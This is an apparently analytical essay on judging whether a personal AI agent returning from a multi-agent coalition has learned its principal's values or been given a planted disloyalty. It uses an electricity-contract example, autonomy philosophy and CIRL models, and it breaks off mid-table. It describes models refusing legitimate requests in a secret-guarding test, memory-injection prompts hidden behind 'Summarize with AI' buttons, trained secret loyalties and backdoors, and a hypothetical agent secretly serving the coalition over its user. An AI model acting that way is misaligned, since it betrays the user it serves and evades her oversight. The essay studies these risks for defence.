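# Telling legitimate value learning from planted disloyalty in a returning AI agent

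## What a returning agent is and what restored loyalty could mean

A personal AI agent is a program that runs on a large language model and carries out tasks for one person. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and waits for the next prompt, it takes a goal and chooses the steps itself. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University, describes agents that search booking sites, compare prices with what they have learned of a user's preferences, and pay with stored payment details, all with little human involvement. The person an agent acts for is its principal, a term from the law of agency, under which anyone who acts for another owes that person a duty of loyalty.

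Agents of this kind are already on sale. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists several that deal with outsiders for one person, including Pine AI, which disputes bills by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses to ask about prices. Britain's competition regulator has considered the case of an agent that monitors prices, negotiates offers and switches providers for a consumer. The law firm Ashurst's summary lists mistaken switches and hidden incentives among the risks.

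Agents with different principals can also form a coalition, a group that shares information, plans or goals. For instance, the agents of many households might pool the households' demand to bargain for a better electricity tariff. Protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent already let agents from different platforms exchange messages and collaborate, but Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that these protocols create no obligation of loyalty to the user.

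A returning agent is one that has left a coalition and is meant to serve only its principal again. It comes back changed by what it read, did and stored there. The principal may welcome some of these changes, but other members of the coalition may have planted some for their own benefit. Telling these apart requires some idea of what it would mean for the agent to be loyal again, which is hard to define. There seems to be no published study that follows an agent into a coalition and back out. The evidence comes from related cases, such as agents under manipulation and models that researchers deliberately gave a hidden loyalty, and it applies only partly to a returning agent.

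### A changed choice of supplier

Suppose Mara has an agent that looks after her electricity contract. It used to choose the cheapest supplier. After some months in a buying coalition with other households' agents, it comes back and picks a more expensive supplier. The coalition favors this supplier, but the supplier also does not sell its customers' data.

One explanation is value learning. The agent found good evidence that Mara cares about privacy and improved its estimate of what she wants, and it still aims to do what she wants. Another is a planted belief. Other members gave the agent false evidence that she cares about privacy, so its goals are unchanged but it is mistaken about what she wants. A third possibility is a planted disloyalty, a disposition others put into the agent that makes it favor their interests over hers. The agent then gives weight to what the coalition wants, and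 privacy is at most the reason it offers.

These explanations call for different repairs. Showing the agent that Mara never cared about privacy corrects a planted belief, and the agent goes back to the cheapest supplier. The same correction may not fix a planted disloyalty, because the agent can stick with its choice and give another reason. Value learning needs no repair, and attempting one would make the agent worse. More than one explanation can also be true. Mara may value privacy while her agent has started to favor the coalition, in which case the choice is right but the agent is still not loyal.

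False evidence can be enough to change a capable model's behavior. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models in scenarios where they advise or bargain for a user. In the financial-advice scenarios, GPT-5.5 changed its recommendations in response to fabricated endorsements and cues of urgency, although it had access to the user's liquidity constraints. The false material was part of what the model read, and nobody had altered its goals.

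### Where a change can sit

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) models an agent's output X as a draw from P(X | θ, C), where θ is the model's weights and any lasting additions to them, and C is the context, the text currently in front of the model. Many agents also keep saved text outside the model, which affects the output only when the agent copies part of it into C. So a stay in a coalition can change the current context, the saved memory files or the weights. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) adds another category, latent memory, which is held in the model's internal states, can persist across interactions and cannot be read like a file.

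The context is the easiest of these to clean, because it lasts only as long as the session. In Mara's case it might hold the coalition's messages, a shared plan and a tariff sheet. But Xu and colleagues point out that if an agent automatically saves what it reads to memory, an instruction that someone slipped into one session can affect later ones.

Companies already try to exploit this. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that aimed to plant something in an assistant's memory. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a ready-made request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that line, it then treats it as the user's preference. Microsoft counted attempts, and their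 success rate varied between assistants and over time. A line that calls a company a trusted source is close to a planted belief, while an instruction to recommend the company first is closer to a planted disloyalty, and one sentence in the memory file can contain both.

Mara can open a file of saved text and delete a line, but she can't do that with weights. According to *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), commercial agents keep their memory almost entirely as text, but a user's history can also be trained into the model's weights. The paper's method trains a small add-on to the weights for each user. The teacher is the unmodified model with the user's recorded history in its prompt. The student is the same model with the add-on but without the history. The student answers questions about the user, and training pulls its word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's.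 On a benchmark of long user histories, the student answered 59.9% of questions correctly, against 47.8% for a system that looked up saved text.

Despite this gain, the add-on gradually loses older facts. It also cannot detect when a fact was never there to learn, so it tends to make up an answer when it should decline. An agent with this kind of memory could therefore report that Mara asked for privacy when she never did, even if nobody planted the claim. Fang and colleagues reduce the problem by checking each answer against the saved text and generating a new answer where the two disagree, which raised accuracy by a further 6.2 points. This check depends on the saved text being accurate, and the coalition may also have written some of a returning agent's text.

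As long as agents keep what they learn in text, a returning agent has the same weights it left with. Mara could then undo the whole stay by deleting every entry the agent made since it joined, but she would also lose the honest lessons. To keep those, she has to sort the entries, and where an entry is stored helps little. "Mara prefers suppliers that do not sell data" is the same line in the same file whether it came from her own remark or from a message sent by another household's agent. To tell the two cases apart, she needs provenance, the record of where a belief, a memory or a weight change came from, and an ordinary memory file may not contain one.

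### Three standards for being loyal again

A snapshot is a saved copy of the agent, with its weights, memory and instructions, from before it joined the coalition. On the snapshot standard, the agent is loyal again if it is equivalent to that copy in a stated respect. The advantage is that one can compare the two agents by running them, without settling what Mara really wants. But the result depends on which respect is chosen. If it is the choice of supplier, an agent that switches suppliers because it has correctly learned that Mara values privacy fails for doing its job. A looser version requires only that both agents make the same choices when they have the same information. This allows for learning, but somebody has to decide which information the snapshot should receive. The standard also works only if the snapshot was loyal. Genasci Smith and colleagues give some reason to doubt that,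 since companies with their own commercial interests build and run these agents, and an AI travel agent could book a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones.

Under one form of the counterfactual standard, the agent is loyal again if it matches what it would have become without improper influence. Under another, it is loyal if it would still side with Mara when her interests conflicted with the coalition's. This standard seems closer to what people mean by loyalty, and it allows for learning, since an agent that would have discovered Mara's taste for privacy anyway still passes. But nobody observed how the agent would have developed without the improper influence. "Improper" also has to be defined before the comparison can be made, because a coalition that shares a true and useful fact about electricity suppliers influences the agent too.

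Huang and colleagues come close to this standard with a formal definition. They define d* as the option o that maximizes V(o | K, Q, S, X_clean), where V is the option's value, K the user's constraints, Q the user's preferences, S the sources the user has authorized, and X_clean the context without manipulation. The agent's decision d has integrity if d = d*, whatever else anyone has added to the context. This works in their benchmark because the researchers wrote both the clean and the manipulated versions, so they know d*. No clean version exists for the months that Mara's agent spent away. Their rule is also stricter than Mara would want. It requires decisions to rest on authorized evidence, regardless of whether outside claims are true, so an agent could fail for acting on something true that it learned about her from an unauthorized source.

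Under the endorsement standard, the agent is loyal again if Mara, suitably informed, approves of what it has become. The electricity and data are hers, she knows better than any saved copy whether she values privacy, and it is easy to ask her. The difficulty is making sure she is suitably informed. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that a consumer may not see the options an agent rejected or how it reasoned. Mara sees the supplier the agent chose and the reason it gave. If the reason appeals to her, she will probably approve of the choice, but her approval may not extend to the disposition that produced it.

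The standards differ most clearly when Mara does value privacy and her agent also favors the coalition. She would endorse the new supplier, and an agent free of improper influence might well have chosen it too. The fault would appear only if the coalition switched its support to a supplier that sells data and her agent followed. So the two forms of the counterfactual standard can give different results, at least for a single choice, and an unqualified "yes, it is loyal again" can mean several things.

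### What makes an agent loyal and what would show it

Each standard is a claim about what loyalty is, which is a separate matter from how to test for it. The two are easy to confuse because the same comparison can serve for both. The replay test gives the snapshot the returning agent's checked information and compares the two agents' choices. Under the looser snapshot standard, agreement over enough cases is what loyalty means, whereas under the counterfactual standard it is evidence of loyalty, which may mislead if the checking missed a false entry. A conflict test varies only the interest of the party that stands to gain from disloyalty, to reveal any preference for that party. It also provides evidence about a disposition, limited to the cases the tester thought to try.

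Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, argues for closing this gap by defining loyalty as keeping promises. Under this definition, which Greenwood calls Observable Contractual Loyalty, a provider promises specific behaviors in a contract, and the agent is loyal if those promises are kept. This is practical because a court can enforce a promise more easily than it can inspect a motive. In a trial run, GPT-4o mini under such a contract met the statutory requirement on confirming transactions in all 40 consumer scenarios, and a model acting as judge passed it on overall fiduciary conduct in 33. Yet one of the sample duties is to make no recommendation "influenced by vendor compensation without disclosure", and a scorer can see the recommendation but has to infer what influenced it. The gap is even wider for Mara, because her agent could keep every promise in its contract for as long as the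 coalition's favorite supplier happens to suit her.

The law of agency does not judge by results alone either. In an example from Genasci Smith and colleagues, a lawyer who uses a client's information to trade stocks breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client suffers no harm. Huang and colleagues apply a similar idea in training, to separate principled resistance from accidental correctness. A correct decision earns a reward of 1 if its reasons are fully supported and 0.5 if they are unsupported, while a wrong decision earns −0.5 or less. This only partly achieves the aim, because the scoring checks each stated claim against its cited evidence but not whether the claims together justify the choice. The stated reasons also may not be the ones that led the agent to its decision.

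An agent can also look loyal because it never leaks a secret, even if it does so by refusing every request. Li and Shi tested 13 models as agents that had to guard a principal's secrets against a pushy counterparty while still doing what the principal asked. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of runs. Three failed in more than half, almost entirely because they refused legitimate requests, such as summarizing the principal's own notes. Similarly, a returning agent that distrusted everything it had learned, and so ignored Mara's real wish for privacy, would be hard to corrupt but of little use to her.

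### Secret loyalties and backdoors

The research closest to planted disloyalty concerns secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. This literature calls that actor the "principal", but "beneficiary" is clearer because "principal" could also mean the person the agent is supposed to serve. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the research organization Forethought, includes in its definition that somebody deliberately caused the model to favor the beneficiary.

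Secret loyalties vary in activation breadth and action-space breadth. Activation breadth is the range of situations that can activate the loyalty, from a narrow trigger the attacker chose in advance to any situation the model judges to be an opportunity. Action-space breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one fixed act to anything it judges would help the beneficiary.

A standard backdoor is at the narrow end of both. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes it as tying a fixed trigger to a fixed response. A backdoor in Mara's agent might make it pick one particular supplier whenever a certain code appears in a tariff sheet, and do nothing otherwise. With a broad secret loyalty, there would be no code to find, because the agent would consider how each decision about her electricity, and perhaps about her bank or her insurance,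 could help the coalition.

Lamerton and Roger built something in between. They trained open-weight models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when the user seemed to hold views that would help that politician if acted on. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and the models were hard to tell from normal ones by questioning them. A plain backdoor trained under matched conditions worked nearly every time after fewer than a thousand examples. The loyalty took longer to train, which they attribute to its greater complexity. If this holds more generally, a broad disposition may be harder to plant than a fixed response to a trigger, but one narrow loyalty in one family of models is weak evidence for that.

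All of this work concerns planting during development. Lamerton and Roger's definition requires installation before deployment. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider attacks ranging from ideological bias through basic backdoors to sophisticated secret loyalties. They name the poisoning of training data as the primary route, either in pre-training, the first and largest phase, or in the post-training that follows. A coalition meets the agent later, when it is already in use, and mostly reaches it through text. Its members may not have intended anything, and Mara may have known all along which supplier they favored. Her agent could therefore put the coalition first without either the intent or the secrecy in the definitions.

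Mara has a snapshot of the agent from before it joined the coalition, so she can compare it with the returning agent to look for anything picked up there. The buyer of a finished model usually has no such earlier copy. The comparison won't reveal a loyalty from the development stage, because the snapshot would already contain it.

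## Philosophical arguments about when a change of values is legitimate

If Mara compared her returning agent with its snapshot, she might find that it now gives more weight to privacy and less to price. She would still have to decide whether to accept the change. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about people for decades. Parents, teachers and friends all shape a person's values, yet most people think brainwashing is different from a good education. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) accepts that nobody is self-made and tries to say when a person's desires are still her own.

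The debate is mostly about autonomy, or self-government, and moral responsibility. Some philosophers think that whether a person's values are her own depends only on her present state of mind, while others think it also depends on how she acquired them. Mara has a similar choice between examining the agent as it is now and trying to find out what happened to it in the coalition.

### Harmony between desires

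In an influential account, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that whether a desire is a person's own depends only on her present attitudes toward it. He separates first-order desires, which are desires to do things, from higher-order desires, which are about other desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving. A desire is a person's own when she identifies with it, meaning roughly that she wants it to move her to act.

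*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert, 2009) discusses two of Frankfurt's examples. Two addicts have cravings so strong that they will take the drug whatever they think about it. The willing addict is glad to have the craving and may be responsible for giving in to it. The unwilling addict rejects the craving, which moves her against her will, so she may not be responsible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups Frankfurt's account with others that require harmony between a motive and the person's own point of view. The accounts differ over whether that point of view lies in the person's higher-order desires, judgments about what is worth doing, long-term plans or what they care about. On a strict version of this view, these attitudes need not be well informed, and it doesn't matter where they came from. So if Mara's agent favored the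 coalition and, on reflection, approved of doing so, the preference would count as its own, even though anyone who could plant the preference might also be able to plant the approval.

Frankfurt's critics also object that if a higher-order desire can make a lower one the person's own, something has to make the higher-order desire her own too, and appealing to a still higher desire only repeats the problem. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit herself so decisively to a desire that no further level is needed. This may explain why she stops reflecting, but it is less clear why the commitment should have authority if somebody else produced it.

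### Responsiveness to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require more than harmony. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) describes a driver who turns right in the normal way, unaware that a fault would have sent the car right even if he had steered left. He guides the car although it could not have gone anywhere else, and Fischer thinks this guidance control is enough for moral responsibility. It requires that the mechanism behind the action, meaning the way the action came about, respond to reasons. To test this, one holds the mechanism fixed, imagines that the person had good reasons to act differently, and considers whether she would have done so in a suitable range of cases.

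Mara could easily test an agent for this by keeping its weights and memory as they are, telling it that the coalition's supplier has raised its price or started selling data, and seeing whether it switches. But the size of the price rise matters. In *Replies* (2000), Fischer and Ravizza discuss the philosopher Alfred Mele's example of Fred, whose fear of leaving home is so strong that he misses his daughter's wedding, though he would have gone out if the house had been on fire. They conclude that Fred is morally responsible for staying in, but they are not inclined to blame him. Similarly, an agent that left the coalition's supplier only after the price had tripled would respond to reasons in some sense, but it would still have cost Mara a lot of money.

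Fischer and Ravizza also think responsiveness to reasons is not enough, because secret brain stimulation could produce a mechanism that has it. They require that the mechanism be the person's own, which it becomes when she takes responsibility for it. Taking responsibility has three ingredients, according to Cyr's *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*. She must see that her choices have effects in the world, accept that she is a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and base this view of herself appropriately on the evidence.

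Fischer and Ravizza apply this to Mary, who has always strongly supported a right to abortion until a surgeon secretly gives her the opposite convictions. Her new outlook responds to reasons, since she would change her mind if she came to recognize good ones. They judge that she is not responsible for acting on it at first, but might become responsible later, for example by finding out about the surgery and accepting her new outlook. Michael Bratman had objected that a surgeon who does this deserves criticism but may still have created a responsible agent. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they find it hard to argue for their judgment, and that intuitions about such cases are unstable.

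### Whether the person would have resisted

Christman's test of autonomy is how a desire developed. Mele (1993) quotes his conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Her lack of resistance must not be explained by anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Mele observed that the rationality condition covered only this past or imagined reflection, and Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted it to cover the present too.

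It is hard to check what a person would have resisted, because nobody can ask her earlier self. With software this is partly possible. Mara could start the snapshot, show it the messages that changed its successor, and ask whether it objects. It might well accept a message that reports something Mara really said and object to an instruction to put the coalition first.

The test would work less well for planted beliefs. If another household's agent forged a remark by Mara, the snapshot would probably accept the forgery for the same reason the original agent did. It could attend to the process properly only if it knew the remark was forged, in which case whoever ran the test would already have found the planted belief. The test also depends on an accurate record of what happened, and a training history can be forged too.

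### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known case, from a 1995 book, is about two philosophers. Ann works very hard at her teaching, research and committee duties. Beth is equally talented but enjoys other things more, and does only as much work as she must. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive. Psychologists identify the values that drive Ann, and brainwashers then secretly give Beth the same values and remove the ones that compete with them. Afterwards Beth is as devoted to philosophy as Ann, and on reflection she fully endorses her new values.

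Ann and Beth are now alike in every respect that Frankfurt considers important, so if Ann governs herself and Beth does not, the difference must lie in their past. Mele argues that Ann developed her values herself, while others imposed Beth's on her, so Beth has only "ersatz self-government". If Mele is right, two agents in the same present state can differ in whether their values are legitimate, and examining that state could not reveal the difference.

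As Talbert explains, Mele's argument that a value needs the right history applies only to values that are "practically unsheddable", which a person cannot get rid of given her actual psychology and circumstances. If Beth could drop her new devotion to work, Mele would not require her to have played a part in acquiring it. By analogy, a line in a memory file that an agent can reconsider and delete seems less troubling than a change to its weights that it cannot undo, even if the same coalition member is responsible for both.

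Philosophers also disagree about why manipulated people seem unfree. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* contrasts two explanations. Incompatibilists, who think nobody can be free if prior causes determine everything we do, point to the victim's lack of ultimate control over her actions. Many compatibilists, who think freedom and determinism can go together, point to damage that manipulation does to her mind. A tester could look for such damage, because it would be part of her present state. Beth seems to have none, because she reflects and plans as well as Ann does. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes another kind of view, on which the victim acquired her values in a way that bypassed her capacities to assess, endorse and sustain them. The brainwashers bypassed these capacities in Beth, even if she still has them.

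### The case against history

Talbert thinks Beth can be fully responsible for what she does after the brainwashing. Her new values inform her judgments about what to do, and those judgments explain her actions in the usual way. He thinks this is enough to make the values hers, at least for purposes of blame. The dean wronged her, but in Talbert's view that doesn't reduce her responsibility. He cites a challenge from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who asks why an evil person's influence should excuse someone when a similar influence from an unlucky natural event would not. For example, a stroke could in principle have left Beth in the same state.

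He also asks what Ann should think if Beth's implanted ambition leads her to sabotage Ann's research and injure her. Telling Ann not to blame Beth would mean treating a deliberate injury like a mauling by a wild animal. If Beth is not responsible now, it is also hard to say when she will be. Mele suggests that people like Beth might lack responsibility only for a time. Talbert replies that Beth already has an adult's understanding, and that the brainwashing will also affect any later review of her values.

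Talbert's last argument is that the demand for a proper history has no natural stopping point. Mele contrasts a different Beth, whom psychologists turn into a killer overnight, with Chuck, who trained himself as a young man to enjoy cruelty without guilt. Chuck seems responsible because he made himself cruel. But only somebody who already found such a life attractive would have chosen it, and Chuck did not choose that attraction. If responsibility for a value requires responsibility for whatever produced it, nobody is responsible for anything.

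Talbert thinks that some victims of manipulation are not responsible. One example is the film *The Manchurian Candidate*, in which brainwashers make soldiers act in ways that bypass their desires and values. Another comes from Warren Quinn, who imagined having an urge to turn on any radio that was off, without seeing any point in doing so. Acting on such an urge shows little about what a person values. A backdoor, with its fixed response to a trigger, is closer to Quinn's urge, while a broad secret loyalty is closer to Beth's new values because it affects how an agent weighs its reasons. This is only an analogy and does not show that language models have values in the sense these philosophers mean.

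Mara loses little by accepting Talbert's arguments, because she mainly wants to know how the agent will serve her. Suppose two agents have the same weights, memory and instructions, but one learned from her remarks and the other from forgeries that happened to be accurate. Apart from chance, they will make the same choices in the same circumstances and serve her equally well. Their histories still matter to her as evidence, because a belief based on a forgery is more likely to be false and because it would be useful to know who made the forgery. Two identical agents can receive different verdicts, as Ann and Beth do, if loyalty requires an agent to match what it would have become without improper influence, but not if loyalty requires it to side with Mara whenever interests conflict.

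Talbert also allows that a person's history may matter in one kind of case. Holding Beth to a promise she made before the brainwashing, unlike blaming her for a theft she commits now, may depend on whether she is still the same person. An agent's duty to its principal is more like that promise, because it began before the coalition and Mara can reasonably expect it to continue whatever the agent has since come to value.

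### Daniel, Elsa and the ability to change course

In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) begins a series of posts about changes in human values. She starts from the premise that human values are malleable, and in the next post she argues that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not. She takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions, and uses it to describe how a change came about. She avoids judging a change by whether the new values are good, because the person's standards for judging them have changed too. She also allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

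Her main examples are two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something valuable. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up with the same harmless taste, but most people would object to what happened to Elsa, so their objection must be to the process.

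Ammann proposes that the difference is how much each person determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first contacts with the cult freely, but its methods then undermined her ability to choose. A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system supplies a stream of videos. Finley did not set out to appreciate jazz, and the system serves its company's commercial interests, but nobody coerced Finley. Ammann treats this as a mixed case and calls her criterion a starting point.

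Readers raised several difficulties in the comments. One pointed out that people often take on the values of a new social group, at first as a pretense and later sincerely, and that this is usually fine. The same reader found problems with other criteria. A ban on chemical interference with the brain would rule out antidepressants. Allowing whatever a person takes voluntarily would cover a drug with an unexpected side effect that causes schizophrenia. Requiring the person's approval in advance fails in a thought experiment where people are offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes them 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept, so a series of voluntary steps could leave someone with values they would never have agreed to at the start.

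The pill is the most worrying of these for a returning agent. A coalition could ask an agent for one small concession at a time, and each concession would slightly change the agent that decides on the next. The ability to stop would protect it less and less, because it would become less likely to want to stop. Comparing the agent after several months with the snapshot, rather than with the previous week's version, would at least show how much it had changed in total.

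Another reader argued that a change could be acceptable even if the person could not stop halfway. Crossing a hanging bridge may be worthwhile even though stopping in the middle is dangerous, and both the present person and a wiser, better-informed version of her might approve of crossing. Ammann replied that there may be no single wiser version to consult, and that it would be hard to know what such a version would accept. She conceded that her criterion will sometimes forbid good changes, but she prefers this to risking much worse outcomes without it.

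### From being one's own to serving someone else

All these accounts are about whether an agent's values are its own. Loyalty is about whether the agent serves its principal, and an agent can be loyal without having values of its own, or the reverse.

Suppose the coalition shows Mara's agent that pooled contracts would lower the bills of poorer households, at a small cost to households like hers. Nobody deceives or pressures the agent. It considers the objections, could leave at any time, and concludes that the coalition's aim matters more than Mara's bill. It then starts choosing suppliers to serve that aim without telling her. Its motives are in harmony and respond to reasons. It attended to how they developed and did not resist, and it kept the ability to change course. By the standards of Frankfurt, Christman and Ammann, and at least the responsiveness part of Fischer and Ravizza's, this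 change of values is unobjectionable. It is also disloyal, whatever one thinks of the coalition's aim. A loyal agent could have told Mara about the poorer households and let her decide.

A planted value could also make an agent more loyal. Suppose an engineer secretly gives an agent a firm devotion to Mara's interests, against its earlier tendencies. This would be much like what happened to Beth.

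A company trained Mara's agent to be loyal to its users, and no earlier version of the agent agreed to this. If it is illegitimate for others to install values, this original loyalty is as illegitimate as anything the coalition added. Treating the coalition's change as worse because it overwrote existing values, while the company was designing a new agent, would only give priority to whoever installed values first. That rule would protect a company that had built in a preference for its own affiliates, and it would count against Mara if she later corrected the agent.

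### What Mara's authorization can add

A better candidate for the difference is that Mara authorized the original loyalty but not the coalition's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy, someone who claims autonomy over part of her life claims that nobody may exercise power over it unless she authorizes it. The autonomy at stake here is Mara's, since the electricity contract is part of her life and she gave her agent power over it.

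The same entry points out that it is hard to explain how a person's own desires could overpower her, because the one who governs and the one who is governed are the same. It is easier to explain how an army could dictate to a president, because they are separate decision-makers with their own points of view. Mara and her agent are also separate, which makes the problem easier in one way. Mara can approve or reject the agent's desires from outside, so the agent's own approval of them does not have to be decisive. If the agent discovers what the coalition did to it and embraces its new values, that might make them its own in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, but it gives Mara no reason to keep them.

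It makes more sense for the user to authorize an aim, such as choosing the contract that best fits what she wants, than to approve every change separately. An agent that needed permission for each new belief about her would hardly learn anything. Once she has authorized the aim, the agent can revise its estimate of what she wants without asking, but it may not replace the aim. This rule separates value learning from planted disloyalty. It allows the agent to use a true fact about her that it learned from another household, but forbids it to take up the cause of poorer households without her agreement, however carefully it reasoned.

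Planted beliefs require a further test, because they leave the agent's aim unchanged. Fischer and Ravizza's idea of responsiveness to reasons is useful here if limited to reasons that bear on what Mara wants. Her agent should change its choice when she corrects it, and it should give little weight to a claim about her that lacks reliable provenance. The agent doesn't need to own its values to do this, just as a thermostat can follow the setting its user chose without owning its target temperature.

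What Mara authorized may be unclear. If she told the agent to join the coalition and cooperate, she presumably accepted some compromises during the negotiations. That doesn't mean she agreed to the agent still favoring the coalition's suppliers after it left. Similarly, Elsa's choice to attend a few meetings wasn't a choice to accept everything the cult then did. Mara could make this clearer by limiting her instruction to the agent's time in the coalition, although she may not think to do so in advance.

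She can also authorize something by mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry considers a person who does one thing because she wrongly believes it is a way of avoiding another. In a sense, she has not authorized what she is actually doing. In the same sense, Mara has not authorized a preference for the coalition if she approves of the new supplier to protect her privacy. The endorsement standard therefore requires her to be suitably informed, as a patient must be before consenting to treatment.

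One could apply Christman's test to Mara instead of the agent, and ask whether she would have objected to the way the agent changed if she had followed the process. She would probably accept the agent learning from her own remarks, but object to it learning from forged ones, even if they were accurate. Unlike asking the snapshot, this leaves the decision to the person whose interests are at stake. But her answer could depend on who describes the process to her and how, and that may be the returning agent.

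The agent could also influence what Mara wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes that manipulation can taint a person's reflective judgments as well as her everyday decisions. Suppose the returning agent regularly sends Mara articles that favor the coalition, and after a year she prefers its suppliers. The agent then estimates her wishes accurately, and she sincerely approves of its choices, but the coalition has got what it wanted by changing her preferences.

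Holding the agent to what Mara wanted before it joined would prevent this, but would also ignore anything she has since come to value for good reasons. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Mara's approval of the coalition's supplier should therefore count for less if she would have objected to how the agent picked the articles.

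## Formal models of learning a principal's values

Mara's agent may revise its estimate of what she wants, but it may not replace the aim of serving her. Machine learning has a mathematical version of this rule, in which the agent tries to maximize its principal's utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how well it suits her. The agent does not know this function, so it learns her values by statistical inference, giving each possible function a probability and updating these probabilities as evidence comes in.

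### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced an influential model of this kind. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers from somebody's behavior the reward function, or scoring rule, that the behavior maximizes. The program should not adopt that function as its own. For example, a robot can learn from a person's morning behavior that she wants coffee, but it should not want coffee itself. In the paper's model, the robot therefore has the fixed aim of maximizing the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what she wants.

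They define the model as a game between a human H, who is the principal, and a robot R, which is the agent:

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world, and A^H and A^R are the sets of actions open to the principal and the agent. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of preferences the principal might have. The reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) gives the reward in state s if the players take actions a^H and a^R and her preferences are θ. P₀ is the distribution from which the starting state and θ are drawn, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Only the principal sees θ, but both players receive the same reward, so the agent can't gain at her expense.

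The agent starts with a probability b(θ) for each possible θ. After evidence e, such as something the principal does, it updates these by Bayes's rule:

b′(θ) ∝ P(e | θ) b(θ)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players have optimal strategies that depend on the agent's past only through its current belief b about θ. If the agent then has to act alone, with no more chances to learn, it does best by acting as if θ were equal to its average under b.

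In their example, the principal values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the agent makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose she makes two staples and the agent infers that θ is somewhere between 0 and 1/3. Its average estimate is 1/6, so it values 90 staples at 75 and 50 of each at 50, and it makes 90 staples.

A principal who knows that the agent is watching may behave differently. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. If she made two staples, an agent that expects her to take the best immediate option would make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she made one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. She does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to teach the agent. The agent should therefore take into account why she made a choice when learning from it.

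Later work has mostly made the model easier to use. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) greatly reduces the computation and drops the requirement that the human be rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for both players to learn near-optimal strategies. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for problems in which a single step can settle the agent's uncertainty.

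The model also assumes that θ is fixed, so an agent built on it would take any change in Mara's behavior as evidence of preferences she had all along, even if the agent's own articles had changed her mind. It further assumes that she has a utility function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. If some values cannot be measured against each other, there may be no fixed sum of money for which Mara would give up her privacy.

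### Whose utility the agent maximizes

In this game, the agent can fail its principal only through ignorance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with economics, where an agent is usually a person with desires of her own. A planted disloyalty gives the agent something like a desire of its own, which requires an extra term. The agent chooses the action a that maximizes

Σ b(θ) U(a; θ) + βC(a)

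The sum is Mara's expected utility under the agent's beliefs, b. C(a) is 1 if action a serves the coalition and 0 otherwise, and β is the weight the agent gives to serving the coalition. A loyal agent has β = 0. Legitimate learning changes only b, while a planted disloyalty raises β. A planted belief also changes only b, but it does so through false evidence.

Suppose supplier X costs £60 a month and sells its customers' data, while Y costs £66 and does not. Privacy is worth either nothing or £10 a month to Mara, and the agent considers these equally likely. It therefore values her privacy at £5 a month, which is less than the extra £6 that Y costs, so it picks X.

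Then the agent comes across a remark in which Mara asks whether a company shares her address. She is three times as likely to ask this if she cares about privacy, so the odds that she cares rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. The expected value of her privacy is now £7.50, which exceeds £6, so the agent switches to Y.

Another agent learns nothing new about Mara, but someone in the coalition has planted a bonus of £2 for Y, so β = 2. Privacy and the bonus together come to £7, and this agent also picks Y. From that choice alone, Mara can't tell the two agents apart.

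She could offer them a third supplier, W, which costs £65, protects her data and has no connection with the coalition. The table shows how each agent values Y and W compared with X, in pounds a month.

| Agent | Y | W | Choice |
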